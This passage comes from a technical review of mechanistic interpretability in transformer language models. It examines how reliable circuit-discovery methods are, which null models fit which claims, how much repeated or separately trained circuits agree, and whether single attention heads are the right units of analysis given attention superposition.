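| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

These losses are small. With 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt, so chance may account for many of the reversals. KL divergence also depends on the whole distribution, while the second measure depends only on the answer, and two reasonable measures can rank nearly equal circuits differently. The problem is more serious with zeros, where 43% of pairs from the learned mask were misranked, at an average loss of 12 points.

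Geng and colleagues suspected that the components inside a circuit were reacting to the replaced signals around them. They chose 100 misranked pairs in which the better circuit led by at least half a point and the misranking also appeared on the test prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals around both circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. For 96 pairs, at least one such restoration made the better circuit rank higher on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

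This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the error, though the team tried up to 50 restorations per pair. The 96% is also hard to judge without knowing how often similar restorations reverse a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues add that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism, so even the better circuit in a pair may not contain the path the model uses.

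### A six-head circuit for particle physics

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied these methods to a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Its task is to tell jets produced by top quarks apart from jets produced by lighter quarks and gluons. They ablated each of the 16 heads in the model's four main attention layers, selected the six whose removal did the most damage, and described them as a chain. In their description, one head in the first layer is the main source, three in the second layer relay its signal, and one in the last layer reads it out. The sixth is a secondary source.

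The performance measure was the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind. Random guessing would score 0.5. The full model scored 0.979, and the six heads alone scored 0.953, 97% of the full model's score. The main source alone scored about 0.87.

Rai and Ganguly then tested 200 random sets of six heads. Their mean score was 0.869 (standard deviation 0.125), about the same as the main source alone. Eight of the sets did at least as well as the chosen circuit, which gives a p-value of $(8+1)/(200+1)$, or 0.045, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the sample is typical, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets of six heads do at least as well. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that the circuit isn't unique and that they did not test whether it is minimal.

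A stricter comparison would also match the number of heads in each layer. The circuit has two heads from the first layer, three from the second, none from the third and one from the fourth. Three of the four heads in the third layer had no significant effect when ablated, so a random set that includes them is at a disadvantage. Only 96 sets match the circuit in this way, so all of them could be tested.

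The evidence for the chain is weaker than the evidence for the set of heads. To test a link, Rai and Ganguly patched the earlier head and measured the length of the resulting change in the later head's output. All 11 possible links between the six heads had an effect clearly above zero. But a length can't be negative, and almost any change to an early head will alter a later one a little. They did not patch the other ten heads, so we can't compare these links with ordinary ones. They argue that random sets generally don't have as clear an interpretation, but nobody has tried to interpret a random set.

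The scores that define the roles are also fragile. Each score is the change in the model's output after patching, divided by the difference in output between the clean and corrupted runs. That difference was only −0.068, while the average outputs for the two kinds of jet differ by about 6. Dividing by such a small number gave the main source a "recovery" of 425%. However, the scores kept the same signs under a second kind of corruption.

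### Which null model can reject which claim?

The 200 random sets were the right comparison for one claim, that these six heads do better than most sets of six. Other claims need other null models:

| Null model | Claim it can reject | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges or paths added to the circuit | This edge matters no more than an arbitrary one | Whether the edges form a chain |
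| Random circuits of the same size | Any circuit this large would do as well | Whether the circuit benefits only from using important layers |
| Random heads from the same layers | Any heads in these layers would do as well | Which connections between the heads matter |
| The trained network with shuffled weights | The search would find an equally good circuit without the learned connections | Whether it found the right circuit in the trained network |
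| An untrained network | The architecture and random weights are enough to produce the result | Whether the result is specific to this task |

None of these directly tests a path. A proposed chain of three heads in GPT-2 small could reasonably be compared with the 1,727 other chains that run through the same three layers and use the same types of input. Patching the proposed chain and a random 20 of these would allow a test at the 5% level, as long as the prompts were not the ones used to find the chain.

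Each of these comparisons needs more than one random draw. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied a model that reads both images and text. They selected 12 sets of 100 heads by how strongly the heads attend to the relevant part of an image. They first tested whether the model needs these heads by blocking their attention to the image. For two of the sets, this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points more than it did when the image was irrelevant. This difference was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average for 250 random sets from the same layers.

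They also tested whether they could control the answer by forcing the heads to attend to a chosen region. None of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than the random sets it was compared with. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and the selected sets scored from −0.30 to 0.17. Comparing against only one random set could therefore have made the selected heads look much better or much worse than chance. The same heads can outperform random sets in a test of one claim but not in a test of another.

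### Circuits that beat their controls

Some small circuits pass well-designed tests by a wide margin. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) selected induction heads by their attention patterns in language models of up to 7 billion parameters, then ablated them together. As controls, Xu ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers, to check whether any heads there would have the same effect, and all the heads in those layers, to see how much damage was possible. In every model, ablating a group of three to six induction heads did much more damage than ablating the random heads.

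The clearest result comes from a 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Removing four first-layer heads lowered its accuracy from about 96% to 20%. Removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect, so neither the number of heads nor their layer can explain the drop.

The evidence from the larger models is weaker. The three largest completed Xu's artificial induction sequences correctly only 1% to 5% of the time even before ablation, so ablation could not lower their accuracy much. Xu used one model to choose the cut-off for selecting heads, then applied it to the others. In a later check, the cut-off captured at least 94% of the effect in each of the three, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of cut-off.

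There is also evidence that searches omit real edges more often than they return false ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods on 16 small models with known circuits. EAP returned an average of 0.85 false edges per model, EAP-IG 0.54, and the paper's own method 0.44. Missed edges made up 72% to 81% of all errors. The low counts show that false edges aren't inevitable, but they may not carry over to larger models, because the models tested are much smaller than GPT-2 small and offer far fewer chances for a false edge.

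## Do separate searches and separately trained models agree?

A circuit may beat every random control, yet a second search may return a different circuit that beats them too. Researchers have compared circuits in three ways, and disagreement means something different in each:

- They repeat a search on the same model with only a trivial change, such as a new random seed. The model is the same, so disagreement means that the search is noisy or that several circuits meet its criteria.
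- They vary choices on which competent researchers differ, such as the type of ablation. Two such searches may ask slightly different questions, so both answers can be right, but a claim that holds only under certain choices should mention them.
- They train the model again from new random weights. Each circuit can then be correct for its own model, and disagreement only limits how far a finding generalises.

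The usual measure of overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each that share 500 therefore have an overlap of 33%, not 50%.

### Twenty searches of one model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched Pythia-160M for an IOI circuit 20 times, changing only the random seed. They used a learned mask that replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros. Of the 11,112 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 50 (0.45%) appeared in all 20.

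The circuits from the 20 runs still agree far more than chance would predict. Each circuit had about 2,300 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. Twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 25,000 edges. Requiring an edge to appear in every run is also a strict test, since an edge that the search finds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 runs. Comparing pairs of circuits is fairer. In GPT-2 small, two IOI circuits from different seeds shared 292 edges, an overlap of 18.5%. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about 27.

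Chen and colleagues then penalised the search for reusing edges from circuits it had already found. The search returned two IOI circuits for GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared only 96 edges. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, although chance would give about 46. They conclude that a model can do one task through many distinct mechanisms, with no indispensable core.

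However, twenty circuits they found with this penalty still shared 11 edges, and with those edges alone, the model scored the right name above the wrong one over 90% of the time. The circuits averaged about 930 edges, so most prompts needed very few of them. Two circuits can therefore differ in hundreds of edges and still get most of their accuracy from the same few.

Three of the 11 edges score 86.7% without the others. They run from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero), and from that head to the output. No edge reaches the head's queries or keys, so it attends equally to every position. In the hand-made IOI circuit, 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. "John" occurs twice in the prompt, so the head probably lowers its score about twice as much as the score of "Mary",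 which leaves "Mary", the right answer, ahead. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers the score of the right answer. The three edges therefore seem to succeed because the head behaves differently in them than in the intact model.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are unnecessary. When they excluded all three, their search found no good circuit for the usual mixture of prompts, but it did find good ones after they split the prompts by the order of the names. The split makes the task much easier because the answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

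They also removed the three edges from the full model. Removing any one barely changed its accuracy, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This is hard to explain if the edges matter only as a single chain, because removing one should then lower accuracy as much as removing two.

### Reordering the heads and renaming the people

ACDC tests the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled this order while keeping the threshold fixed. When they replaced activations with those from other prompts, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges were in every circuit. When they used zeros instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 were in every circuit. The testing order therefore determines about half of the average circuit in the first case and most of it in the second.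 We would expect this if many edges can substitute for each other, since ACDC tends to remove whichever it tests first.

EAP has no such order, so Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. The names shouldn't matter to a mechanism for IOI, but the circuits differed, and their overlap fell as EAP kept more edges. One likely reason is that edges further down the ranking have nearly equal scores, so small changes can reorder them. The EAP circuits also performed relatively poorly on IOI, which makes them weak evidence that the model has several working mechanisms.

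### How can different edges do the same job?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests this with a simple copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and must then give the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new prompts each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

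Each of the 75 resulting circuits did better than 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This is a fairly weak test, because the random edges didn't have to form connected paths. In a stricter test, removing the circuit from the model lowered accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

Circuits from the same band overlapped by 79% on average in the smallest model but only 38% in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped by one to three percentage points less. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

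The circuits' performance suggests otherwise, since on average they were only two to three points more accurate on their own band than on the others. In the largest model, though, circuits found with rarer words got 92% right on more common words, while circuits found with common words got only 72% right on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

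Most of the accuracy came from edges shared by several conditions. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In every model above 70 million parameters, adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit's accuracy. Looking only at edges that appear in every condition can therefore make a shared mechanism seem absent.

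The strict core contained an unusually large share of previous-token heads. In the four larger models, it also had a high concentration of heads attending from the end of the prompt to the target, as induction heads should. These heads had higher K-composition scores with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. The usual score ignores Pythia's rotary position embeddings, so this is rougher evidence than it would be for GPT-2. The pattern still fits the two-step mechanism researchers had found in small models.

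Edges can therefore vary while the function stays much the same, because a circuit may contain a few edges that produce most of its effect and many that are borderline. When the researchers ranked the edges separately with EAP-IG, the core edges were well inside the cut-off, while most of the edges specific to one band were near or beyond it. A small change in the prompts can push such edges in or out of the circuit. Another route between the same components may also be able to replace an edge. In the largest model, the strict core's accuracy was 85 points higher when the researchers kept every outgoing edge from its components instead of only the edges ACDC had selected. Comparing components can therefore suggest close agreement even when comparing edges does not.

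To test whether this method would notice two mechanisms if they existed, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Direct ablations confirmed in six models that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. In all six, repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms, but two similar chains of heads would be harder to tell apart.

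They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the model gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer, so the swaps show that the answer has the same format for rare and common words but are weaker evidence of how the model found it.

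### Would two analysts credit the same layers?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two auditors with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Mahale varied seven choices, including the search objective, the ablation, the metric and the threshold, and took every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

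The claims differed in 73% of pairs. The most common claim was that early layers were responsible for the behaviour (41% of circuits), followed by late layers (28%). Much of the disagreement came from size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, the claims still differed on which layers were responsible in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

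Discovered circuits are therefore more stable than random ones on average, but the average hides a large effect of size. The results for each size use a claim that includes the size label:

| Edges in the circuit | Discovered circuits: pairs that disagree | Random circuits: pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 200 | 34–58% | 64–73% |
| 500 to 2,000 | 43–57% | 0–14% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

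A random set of 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP, so it always leads to the same claim. The discovered circuits are more concentrated, and different analyses concentrate them in different layers. The overall disagreement rate is only 27% because more than a third of the discovered circuits had at least 5,000 edges, and those never disagreed. The rate is higher for the smaller circuits that researchers usually draw, so the choice of analysis matters more for them.

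Standardizing any one choice would leave most of the disagreement in place. Using the same metric made the most difference, reducing disagreement from 73% to 59%. Using the same random sample of prompts reduced it by only 0.1 percentage points, so a researcher who tests stability only by changing the seed could miss nearly all of the variation. These numbers come from one model and one task.

The median overlap between circuits was 4%, but this figure also depends on the circuits' sizes. About 18% of the pairs compare a circuit of 10 edges with one of 10,000, and such a pair can't overlap by more than 0.1%.

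Mahale also argues that the circuits don't all share one mechanism, because they succeed on different prompts. Cohen's kappa between circuits was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement we would expect by chance from each circuit's accuracy. But the smallest circuits, a third of the sample, were right only about 51% of the time, and low agreement between circuits that are guessing isn't evidence of separate mechanisms. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the most accurate circuits, which is stronger evidence. Those circuits make few mistakes, though, and different ablations may cause errors on different borderline prompts.

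Correcting for chance agreement also weakens a result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong in 78–93% of cases. The circuits' average accuracy in those models was 88–96%, so they would agree in 79–92% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated. The evidence for a common mechanism therefore has to come from the shared core and from how well circuits transfer between bands.

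### Comparing separately trained models

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training forced 75% of the weights to zero. On proofs that both models solved, the two models' ten highest-ranked attention heads had an average overlap of 0.67.

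Almost all of this agreement came from how the software handled ties. It ranked heads by their number of connections, and many heads tied. It broke ties by picking the head with the lowest index, so it often picked heads with the same index in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

They also grouped connections by layer and type and compared the top ten groups. The overlap was 0.163, against a random baseline of 0.155, so there was no clear evidence that the two circuits shared structure. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap did exceed the baseline. Repeated searches of a single model seemed much more consistent, with an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but at 75% sparsity the random baseline was already 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap of 0.8 can therefore be almost no evidence of agreement, while the 18.5% overlap that Chen and colleagues found was about 12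 times chance.

A circuit can contain parts that matter even if it doesn't resemble another model's circuit. In the sparse model, Sheng and Fu removed components that belonged to the circuits for proofs with several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed at or above 99.5%.

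These two models differed in more than their starting weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, isolated the effect of retraining by training 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers, using 50 random seeds for most designs and five for those the size of GPT-2 small. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention patterns on the same prompts. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and then rose again.

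Heads in the middle layers also varied most across seeds in the other deep designs. This matters for long chains because the induction and S-inhibition heads that link the two ends of the IOI circuit are in the middle layers of GPT-2 small. The variation depends partly on training. The AdamW optimiser, which continually shrinks the weights, made heads in deeper models more similar across seeds and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Longer prompts made the heads look less similar.

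The similarity score takes the best match among all the heads in a layer, so even unrelated heads can score fairly well. It also measures only where heads attend, so a high score doesn't show that two models contain the same chain. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but they measured its similarity differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

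Agreement may be better if we compare roles instead of individual heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that followed the IOI circuit through training and across Pythia models of different sizes. The algorithm stayed the same even though the heads in the circuit changed. However, Muşat's three 12-layer models learned very different chains for the same retrieval task.

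### When several explanations fit equally well

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a test by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) of whether circuits are identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that enough data would determine them uniquely. They trained MLPs on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation.

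Finding a circuit and then interpreting it produced many valid explanations, and so did proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. One network could contain several circuits that made no errors, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal states under intervention. The number of explanations grew rapidly with network size.

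One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a hidden unit is high only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" means true, the unit computes AND. If "low" means true, the unit is true whenever at least one input is true, so it computes OR. The activations are the same in both cases, and for units in the middle of a network, the task doesn't determine which value means true.

Researchers need a stricter criterion or a different kind of experiment, such as patching a whole path, to decide between explanations that make the same predictions on every prompt.

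The MLPs in these experiments were much simpler than a language model. Chen and colleagues offer a counting argument for transformers. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, some circuits must produce almost the same output because there are so many possible circuits, just as two people in a large enough crowd must share a birthday.

How broadly this argument applies depends on which outputs the circuits have to match. GPT-2 small has about $10^{1937}$ possible circuits with 1,000 edges. If we compare only one score per prompt, such as the logit difference, and can distinguish 1,000 values of it, then $n$ prompts allow $10^{3n}$ combinations of scores. At least two circuits must therefore match on all prompts in a set of about 640. If they had to match on all of the roughly 50,000 logits, the count wouldn't guarantee a match on even one prompt. Two circuits that match each other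 may also differ from the full model, but the proof assumes that they match it. The argument makes it plausible that many circuits can pass narrow tests, but doesn't show that the model uses them all.

### Redundant routes or a weak search?

If repeated searches find different circuits, the model may have several routes to the same answer, or the search may be unable to tell which edges the model relies on. Backup heads show that models can be redundant, and the effect of head order on ACDC shows that an arbitrary setting can change the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes three causes of variation: noisy extraction, several subgraphs that work equally well, and real redundancy in the model. Its results directly support only the first two. According to the paper, evidence for redundancy would have to come from ablating several circuits.

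Suppose two searches return circuits A and B, which both work in isolation. One could remove from the full model only the edges that A has and B lacks, then only those that B has and A lacks, and then both sets:

| If the edges that differ are | Remove A's | Remove B's | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| two independent routes | Model still works | Model still works | Model fails |
| unnecessary | Model still works | Model still works | Model still works |
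| all necessary in the full model | Model fails | Model fails | Model fails |

Chen and colleagues did a related test on their two IOI circuits, which share only 96 edges. Removing all of circuit A lowered the full model's accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges were still in place. If B were a fully independent route, the model should still have been able to do the task. Removing B instead of A lowered accuracy to the same level.

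The most likely explanation is that both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share. This fits the finding that 11 edges were in all 20 circuits and did most of the task alone. The remaining edges could still include real alternatives, and setting many activations to zero could stop a second route from working. The search also favours this outcome, because its training rewards circuits whose removal breaks the model. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that the model contains two almost separate mechanisms for IOI.

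Stricter training goals also seem to make searches find more similar circuits. Chen and colleagues ran a learned-mask method called Edge Pruning with two goals. When they trained the mask only to get the IOI answer right, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6%. When they trained it to match the model's whole next-token distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from using too loose a goal. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the stricter goal keeps extra edges that help predict other words but have nothing to do with IOI. Testing whether the additional shared edges affect the choice between the two names could help separate these explanations.

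The case for redundancy may be stronger in larger models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, edges found in all five conditions kept 53% of the circuit's accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model but only 14% in the largest. The two models have the same number of layers and heads, so the search has no more edges to choose from in the larger one. The larger model may have more alternative routes, as the researchers suggest. But ACDC also used a higher threshold for that model and kept a smaller share of its edges, which would make the selection of borderline edges more random.

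## Is the single attention head the right unit?

Repeated searches can also disagree because they use the wrong units. Almost every diagram so far has whole heads as its nodes, but later layers read only the sum of what the heads write. Suppose two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern $A$. For any matrix $M$,

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W^1_{OV}x_j + \sum_j A_{ij}\,W^2_{OV}x_j \;=\; \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W^1_{OV}+M)\,x_j + \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W^2_{OV}-M)\,x_j$$

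Part of one head's contribution can move to the other without affecting later layers, as long as neither new matrix exceeds the maximum rank for a head. The task determines the sum of the two heads' outputs but not each head's share of it.

An arrow from head A to head B can therefore mislead even if patching confirms it. Several heads may share A's function, in which case the arrow shows only part of the step. Or B may have two unrelated functions, using A's output for one while head C uses the result of the other. The arrows from A to B and from B to C would then both be real, but they wouldn't form a chain.

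### A rule that takes two heads

Elhage and colleagues found that a single head can't learn "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also favouring "keep … in bay". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2023 describes toy models built around this conflict. The team trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain rules held more often than chance. In each rule, an earlier token and the current token together predicted the next one. The rules conflicted because they shared an earlier token but had different current tokens and different predictions. When there were more conflicting rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads. The team called this attention head superposition, by analogy with networks that represent more features than they have neurons.

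The July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) explains how a two-head version works. Take the rules "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5":

- Head P always attends to the current token. It predicts 4 after 1, and 5 after 2.
- Head Q attends to 0 if the text contains one, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of P's output.

If 0 is present, P's prediction stands. Otherwise, the two heads cancel and the model treats all tokens as equally likely. Two heads can implement many such rules without error, so Anthropic was no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word. The trained heads also didn't separate this cleanly, and each implemented a subset of the rules.

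A search could easily get this circuit wrong. On texts that contain 0, Q writes nothing, so replacing its output with zeros has no effect and the search drops Q. The remaining diagram shows only P, which suggests that the model predicts 4 after every 1. Patching Q with its output from a text without 0 would reveal its role.

The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model that fits the name better. The team generated data from five "true" heads, each with a random OV matrix and sparse attention patterns. They then trained a model to imitate the combined output with only two heads. The model received the five true attention patterns and learned a table of mixing weights, which it used to combine both the patterns and the OV matrices. If $m_i$ is the pair of weights for true head $i$, the two heads together write

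$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A^i\, W^j_{OV}\, x$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the ones we want. The others apply one head's OV matrix to the positions another head attends to, and they disappear only if $m_i$ and $m_j$ are perpendicular. Five vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another. If they were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would interfere with a weight of 0.31. A non-linear function after the heads can remove some of this interference, and the interference does less harm if the heads rarely write to the same place. Anthropic found that the five weight pairs formed a striking geometric arrangement when the OV matrices were sparse, but generally saw no sign of superposition when they were dense.

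Researchers can sometimes undo the spreading across heads in toy models. *Gated Attention Blocks* reports training a modified attention layer to imitate models that had learned conflicting rules, with a penalty that favours sparse use of heads. The modified layer assigned each rule to a single head.

### Separate information, shared heads

If a model stores the information for different functions separately, those functions might also stay in separate heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) tests this with transformers trained on sequences from several independent hidden processes, or factors. The model has to update an estimate of each factor, and the mathematics of the processes determines the correct update. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had found that transformers trained on such data learn to store the factors in perpendicular subspaces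 of the residual stream.

The attention heads needn't follow the same division. In the ICML paper's models, some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on one factor, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the processes' eigenvalues, which govern how the influence of old evidence fades.

A small example shows why sharing can be efficient. Suppose factor 1 needs evidence from $d$ tokens back with weight $0.7^d$, and factor 2 needs it with weight $(-0.7)^d$. Attention weights can't be negative, but a head's OV matrix can write with either sign. One head can attend at even distances and another at odd distances. Ignoring a constant scale for each head, which its OV matrix can supply, the weights are:

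| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even head | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Odd head | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.343 |
| Factor 1: even + odd | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.343 |
| Factor 2: even − odd | 1 | −0.7 | 0.49 | −0.343 |

Both heads help estimate both factors, although the factors occupy perpendicular subspaces. Neither head's attention pattern resembles the pattern required to estimate either factor, and ablating either head makes both estimates worse.

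The ICML paper proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with how their OV matrices route information into a given subspace. In the example, a calculation of this kind recovers the last two rows of the table from the two rows above them. The measure also suggests a test for individual heads, in which a head is a reasonable unit for a factor if it supplies nearly all of that factor's combined pattern and contributes little to any other. Both heads in the example fail this test. Researchers can apply it here because they designed the task and know the subspaces, but in a language model they would first have to find them.

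### Signs of spreading in language models

In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 report on unfinished work at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to find better units directly. They trained a layer with many heads to imitate one attention layer of a language model, with a penalty that pushed each new head towards simple QK and OV matrices. Some of the new heads followed specific rules of the "keep … in mind" kind, and others seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The layer was hard to train with large numbers of heads, and the team had no clear score for choosing between the many possible penalties. They concluded that the approach could probably work but wouldn't be easy, and turned to narrower experiments.

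In one of these, the team kept the original attention patterns and trained 100,000 units, called features, to reproduce the information an attention layer moves between tokens. Each feature could use any weighted mixture of the layer's heads. When the team restricted each feature to one head, usually two to four times as many features had to be active to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens.

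Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. It suggests that many functions use more than one head, but simple redundancy could also explain it. If two heads do the same job, a feature restricted to one of them will miss part of the output.

They found a similar pattern across layers. One set of features trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separately trained sets. The team chose those layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so some of the reduction may come from heads that copy the same information in both layers.

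In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights themselves in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces and trained the pieces so that only a few mattered on any given text. The model's output also had to stay about the same when an adversary chose which of the supposedly unimportant pieces to ablate. This test is stricter than one fixed ablation and makes errors less likely to cancel by chance.

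The attention pieces typically spanned several heads, even for attention to the previous token, which most circuit diagrams assign to a single head. The method doesn't favour pieces that stay inside one head, so the result shows that a compact description of this model uses pieces that span several heads. It doesn't show that the model has more functions than heads or that they interfere.

### What an attention score responds to

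Another option is to keep the heads but describe what they read and write in finer detail. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. In an attribution graph, the nodes are features, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to a later one on a particular prompt. Anthropic's early attribution graphs treated attention patterns as fixed, so they could show that information had moved from an earlier token to a later one, but not why a head had attended to the earlier token.

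Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with QK attributions. They write the stream at position $i$ as active features, a constant bias and a remaining error:

$$x_i = \sum_f a_f(i)\, v_f + b + e_i$$

Here $a_f(i)$ is how strongly feature $f$ is active and $v_f$ is its direction. Substituting this into both sides of the attention score gives

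$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; v_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; \text{terms involving } b \text{ and } e$$

again leaving out the constant scaling factor. This is the same expansion as for two-layer models, except that it splits the stream by what it represents instead of by which head wrote it. Each term states how much one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position raise or lower the score. The terms add up to the exact score because the formula includes the errors.

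For each edge from a source feature $s$ at position $j$ to a target feature $t$ at position $i$, they also calculate each head's share, called its head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s(j)\, a_t(i)\,\big(v_t^{\top} W^h_{OV}\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

An edge that crosses many layers could pass through an enormous number of head sequences. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer. A chain of heads then appears as a series of features with named contents, and several heads can share one edge. The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may describe only the prompt being studied.

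The researchers applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The older graph had an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction. The new analysis adds K-composition, in which one group of heads marks "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt", and later heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the later heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead.

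This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, probably because those other heads otherwise compensate. A diagram with one arrow into one induction head would therefore understate how many heads do this job.

In another example, features alone didn't explain the model's answer. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" feed the answer in both cases, but different heads carry them. "Concordance" heads attend when the colour fits the object, and "discordance" heads attend when it doesn't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished correct from incorrect sums. A graph that added up the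 contributions of all heads would hide the step that determines the answer.

QK attributions explain a position's attention score, but the attention it receives also depends on the scores of competing positions. The attributions also depend on the dictionary of features used. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace how the model computes that feature because error terms hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

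### Several jobs in one head

A head that looks specialised on one task may do something else on ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking this. The tool shows what a head attends to across a large sample of texts and calculates feature attributions for its QK and OV matrices.

One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku does induction on sounds. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break that followed "dream" in an earlier line. Its QK matrix matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound, and its OV matrix copies the line break. This is the standard induction mechanism with a looser match, so "induction head" is still a fair name even though no token repeats.

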